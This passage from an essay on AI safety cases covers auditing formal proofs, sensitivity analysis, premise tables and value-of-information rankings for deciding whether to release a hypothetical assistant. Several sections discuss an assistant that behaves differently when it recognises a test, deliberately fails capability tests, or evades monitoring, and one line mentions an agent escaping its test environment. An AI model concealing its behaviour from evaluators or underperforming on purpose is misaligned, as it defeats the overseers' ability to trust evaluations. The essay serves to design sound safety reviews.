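Four of the six unfinished proofs also had the wrong specification. They compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the rule for loading one, so finishing them would not have helped.

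A copying error made a theorem's premises contradictory by requiring the same number to be both 0 and 1. The theorem therefore gave no information about the instruction, which turned out to be correct.

The premise that excluded valid inputs hid a bug. One instruction adds two numbers to get the address of the next step, and the official standard says to set the last binary digit of the sum to zero. SP1 did not do this. The theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four, so it did not cover the inputs on which SP1 failed. This premise was visible in the public code, where a comment described it as something a newer version could prove. Testers found the bug by running a standard set of 64 tests, and Succinct then fixed it. Gunton thinks the practical effect may have been small, because compilers almost never produce such addresses.

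After the bug became known, Alex Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem with its conclusion and assumptions and compare each with the official standard. This revealed the contradictory premises and the wrong specifications. A reviewer could ask for the same check on any formal safety proof. Gunton also recommends that developers prove a few theorems about the whole system instead of many small ones, and record exactly which version of the software the proofs cover.

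### What drug regulators ask for

Drug regulators expect companies to examine what happens if an assumption is wrong. The European Medicines Agency published the international guideline on this as *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), and the US regulator, the FDA, published it as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Before a trial, the company defines exactly which effect it wants to estimate. It then chooses a method, specifies it in enough detail for an outsider to repeat, and plans sensitivity analyses of the method's assumptions. These analyses must estimate the same effect, so that the company can't change the question after an awkward result.

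A common form is tipping-point analysis, which looks for the breakdown point of an assumption about missing data. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 100 people and a placebo to another 100. In the placebo group, 40 recover. In the drug group, 20 people drop out and 36 of the other 80 (45%) recover. If the dropouts recovered at the same rate, the drug group had 45 recoveries in all. The drug's advantage disappears only if four or fewer of the 20 dropouts recovered. Doctors can then discuss whether a 20% recovery rate among dropouts is plausible, which is easier than discussing whether the data are "missing at random". stat-wiki's *Sensitivity Analyses for Estimands*, an unofficial set of notes, lists the lack of such an analysis among the FDA's common complaints.

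The notes also say that each sensitivity analysis should change one assumption at a time, so that readers know which one caused a difference. Such analyses can't reveal the joint failures that a breakdown frontier shows.

### A premise table

A premise table for the assistant can combine these practices. Suppose again that the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most 0.1% and the reviewer will accept 1%. The company can use the difference to replace the exact premises with weaker ones:

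| | P1: requests | P2: harm checker | P3: behavior under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | No group's share of deployment requests differs from its share of test requests by more than 0.5 percentage points | The checker catches at least 80% of harmful outputs | The assistant behaves differently from how it would in a test on at most 0.375% of requests |
| Where the argument uses it | Applying test results to customers' requests | Estimating harm from the checker's flags | Applying behavior in tests to behavior in use |
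| Evidence | Requests from a small early release | People's rereading of a sample of unflagged answers | None |
| Confidence range | 80–95% | 80–95% | 40–80% |
| Breakdown point if the other two premises hold exactly | 0.9 percentage points | 10% caught | 0.9% of requests |
| Observation that would show it false | A group whose share changes by more than 0.5 points | A representative set of harmful answers of which the checker misses more than 20% | A failure rate above 1% in use while P1 and P2 hold |

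The numbers are invented, but the limits in the first row are consistent with each other. A checker that catches 80% of harmful outputs allows a true failure rate of 0.125% in testing. Adding 0.5 points for different requests and 0.375 for different behavior gives exactly 1%. If later evidence showed that the requests differed by 0.6 points, the company would have to improve the checker, find a tighter limit for P3 or accept that the guarantee no longer covers the deployment.

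The last row helps separate premises people can test from those they can't. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly recommends that a safety case state what observed behavior would make it invalid. The company can look for observations that would count against P1 and P2 before a full release, but the observation that would count against P3 is the harm the theorem was supposed to rule out.

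The table also needs entries for assumptions the theorem doesn't state as conditions: that "harmful" means what people intend, that the model of the assistant includes its tools and memory, and that the proof checker is sound. On proof checking, the Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a tool called comparator for them. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, and the tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, using only permitted axioms. Even then, according to the reference, users have to assume that no single bug affects all the checkers they ran, that the isolated environment for building the proof is secure, and that the trusted person wrote the right statement.

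### Load-bearing and vulnerable premises

A company can't investigate everything in the table at once. RAND, an American research institute, faced a similar difficulty when it helped the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed asking whether the plan would have to change significantly if an assumption were false, and whether some plausible event could make it false within the planning period. In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the answer to the first question is yes and "vulnerable" if the answer to the second is yes. He concentrates on assumptions that are both.

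The Army assumed, for instance, that its long-range weapons would be effective. This assumption was load-bearing, because the Army's plans relied on those weapons. The Army also assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, but that assumption wasn't load-bearing, because the plans would have stayed the same without allies.

Breakdown points can measure how much load the assistant's premises carry. In the table, P1 and P3 carry more load than P2 because their breakdown points are both below one percentage point. Both are also vulnerable over a year, since new customers will arrive and an updated assistant may be better at recognizing tests. A planner using the method would therefore focus on P1 and P3. But the method was designed to help planners watch for failures and prepare for them, and it doesn't address whether anyone can get useful evidence now.

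### The value of information

Decision theorists rank investigations by how much they can improve a decision:

value of an investigation = expected value of the best decision after it − expected value of the best decision without it

The company should investigate when this value exceeds the cost. An investigation has no value if the company would make the same decision whatever the result, even if the result would be interesting.

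Suppose the company gains 35 units by releasing the assistant if all three premises hold, loses 65 if any of them fails, and gains nothing by withholding it. Release is then worthwhile only if the company is more than 65% confident that all three hold. The earlier figures were 90% for P1, 90% for P2 and 75% for P3. If the premises are independent, the company's confidence in all three together is 60.75%, so it should withhold the assistant for now.

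The company can choose among three investigations:

- **P1:** It compares the test set with a month of requests from an early release. The comparison has a 95% chance of a good result if P1 is true, and a 40% chance if P1 is false, because later customers may be different.
- **P2:** It measures how many typical harmful answers the checker catches, which settles whether P2 is true.
- **P3:** It runs the test from the discussion of Assurance 2.0, with a 95% chance of a pass if the assistant can't conceal its behavior and 80% if it can.

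| Investigation | Confidence in all three premises after a good result | Decision after a good result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 64.5% | Withhold | 0 |
| P2 | 67.5% | Release | 2.25 |
| P3 | 63.2% | Withhold | 0 |

P3 is the least certain premise, but the available test of it can't raise confidence enough to change the decision. The study of P2 can change the decision, and it has a 90% chance of a good result. Release would then bring an expected 2.5 units, so the study's expected value is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 units.

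These values change if the study confirms P2. Release then becomes the default decision, and a bad result on P1 or P3 would prevent it, so the comparison of requests is now worth about 3.5 units and the test for P3 about 2.3. A company that ranked the investigations only once and crossed off those worth nothing would miss this change.

P3 also remains the best target for research into new tests. A perfect test of P3 would be worth 12 units at the start, more than five times as much as the study of P2. By this calculation, a company choosing among today's tests should have different priorities from a funder deciding which tests researchers should try to invent.

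### Ranking doubts by impact, probability and effort

Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose a simpler ranking for defeaters. Developers first deal with any doubt that threatens the logic of the argument, then with any that would force them to restructure the argument or make major changes to the system. These come first because a large change could make work on smaller doubts useless. For the assistant, a suspicion that the theorem's premises contradict each other would go to the front of the queue. Developers give each remaining doubt a score:

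score = (weight × probability + weight × impact) / (weight × effort)

Probability, impact and effort each have their own weight. Probability is the chance that the doubt is justified, impact is how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if developers refuted the doubt, and effort is a subjective rating from 0 to 1.

Their example concerns a plan to detect new kinds of AI-enabled cyberattack and quickly take the system offline. One doubt is that attacks might go unnoticed for weeks, as some ordinary cyberattacks have. This doubt scores 1.38, given a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08, an effort of 0.6 and all weights equal to 1. Another doubt, that executives under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure, scores 0.85, so developers should investigate the doubt about unnoticed attacks first.

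For the assistant, refuting the doubt about either P1 or P2 would add 0.07 to the confidence that all three premises hold, and refuting the doubt about P3 would add 0.20. If the effort is 0.5 for P1, 0.2 for P2 and 1 for P3, the scores are 0.34, 0.84 and 0.45, so P2 again comes first. If all three took equal effort, P3 would come first, so the order depends heavily on the effort ratings, which are subjective.

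The score has other weaknesses. It adds probability and impact, so a likely but irrelevant doubt can score highly. In the cyberattack example, the doubt about unnoticed attacks would still score 1.25 if its impact were zero. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recognize that the weights matter a great deal and recommend checking how the ranking changes with them. The score also treats a premise that can't be checked as if it were only laborious to check, since effort can't exceed 1. It is still useful for sorting a long list quickly. The company can then calculate the value of information for the few doubts at the top.

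### What to ask for when nobody can check a premise

If no available investigation can settle a premise, a reviewer can ask the developer to change the argument or the deployment.

The most thorough change is to prove a theorem that doesn't need the premise. seL4 users once had to trust the compiler that translated the kernel. On some processors they no longer have to, because an automatic tool proves that the translated code matches the source. The assistant's developer can't remove P3 as easily, but it could accept a weaker conclusion. Suppose a small verified program lets the assistant send only answers from an approved list of 500. The theorem that customers never receive any other answer doesn't depend on how the assistant behaves under test. The assistant would be much less useful and might still choose the wrong answer from the list, but it couldn't send anyone instructions for making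 a poison unless someone had approved them.

Another option is to test the premise's consequences. The test for P3 in the example is worthless because 80% of assistants that conceal their behavior pass it. If only 20% of them passed a better test, a pass would raise confidence in all three premises to 76%, and the test would be worth about 8 units. Developers can estimate this pass rate by training copies of the assistant to behave differently in tests and counting how many pass. The estimate may be too low, because a system that learned to conceal its behavior by itself might do it better than the copies.

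The reviewer can also ask for a second argument that doesn't share the premise, as in cryptography's hybrid schemes. Even a weak argument can help. If it deserved only 40% confidence by itself, and nothing could undermine both arguments, confidence that at least one was sound would rise from 61% to 76%. If the second argument rests on a limit to the assistant's abilities, the developer has to support it without relying on tests the assistant could deliberately fail.

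Monitoring gives people a chance to act when a premise fails after release. Dewar and colleagues use the term "signpost" for an event or threshold that shows an assumption is becoming more vulnerable. A company should choose its signposts before release and decide how it will respond to each. For example, reviewers could read 300 randomly chosen answers a day. If more than 1% of all answers were harmful, the reviewers would have at least a 95% chance of finding a harmful one on the first day. But if the assistant deliberately caused harm on one request in a million, they would need about 27 years to have the same chance of finding a case.

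Dewar and colleagues warn that signposts must not be open to deliberate deception, which is the concern with P3. Barrett, Fox and colleagues add that monitoring for new kinds of attack is difficult because people may not recognize an attack they haven't imagined. They suggest putting more emphasis on the ability to recover.

Finally, the company can narrow the deployment until the premise is easier to defend or matters less. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers protect nuclear plants by setting limits on pressure, temperature and flow. Within those limits, they can show that the plant is safe without measuring everything that happens in the core. A bank could restrict its assistant to questions about fees and opening hours, which would make P1 easier to support. Dewar would call this a shaping action, because it makes the premise more likely to hold. The bank could also have employees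 read every answer before sending it, which would be a hedging action against the failure of P3, because it limits the damage without making P3 more likely to hold.

### Objections to premise tables

A long list of premises can hide the vital one. In SP1, the faulty premise about jump addresses appeared among routine conditions, such as that a table row represents a real instruction and not padding. Dewar notes that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them trivial or secure. A developer could put only the load-bearing premises in the main table and the rest in an appendix, but this would make it possible to hide an awkward premise in the appendix. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to include too many assumptions rather than too few, and to get approval from the organization's leaders before dropping any important ones. A safety case could name the executive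 who approved which premises went in the appendix. Reviewers should also read the appendix, perhaps with an AI agent doing the first pass, as in the audit of SP1.

Unstated premises are a more serious problem because they never reach either list. A proof checker would reject a formal proof that used an unwritten premise, but people can still overlook premises about whether the formal model fits the world. seL4's developers acknowledge such a risk in their treatment of memory, where the proof assistant doesn't force them to list every necessary condition, so users have to trust that they did. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the proposal for guaranteed safe AI covers only three of the eight steps in traditional safety engineering. They think it gives too little attention to hazard analysis, where engineers work out how the system could cause harm, and to checking that the safety requirements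 deal with every hazard. Engineers would notice a missing premise during those steps.

The Army's plans also left assumptions unstated. Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions behind a proposed concept for future operations, eight of which the documents didn't state. They print nine of the 23 as examples, and only the unstated ones among those arguably meet their own test for importance.

Dewar suggests showing outsiders the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which encourages them to add something that seems obvious. Reviewers can also imagine that the system has already caused a disaster and ask which premise must have failed. If that premise isn't in the table, it should be added. OpenAI's testers might have found the flaw in their environment if they had imagined an agent escaping through each connection in turn. Since some premises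 will still be missing, the table should end with an entry for unlisted premises and a figure for how much doubt they add. The company could base this figure on how many important premises outsiders had found missing from its earlier safety cases.

The remaining objection is that developers choose the numbers, so a developer who wants to release a system can report high confidence in every premise. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can affect safety cases that developers write for themselves. Drug companies reduce a similar temptation by specifying their main analysis before they see the results. Before testing, an AI company could likewise publish the premise table, the tests it plans and the results that would stop the release.

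Breakdown points are harder to manipulate than confidence levels, because anyone can recalculate them from the theorem and the acceptable failure rate. A reviewer can also calculate how much confidence the decision requires and ask what supports it. In the release example, the company needs 65% confidence that all three premises hold. If it has 90% confidence in each of P1 and P2, it needs just over 80% in P3. If a developer raised its confidence in P3 from 75% to 81% without new evidence, the decision would change from withholding the assistant to releasing it, and the reviewer could see that this increase was the reason.
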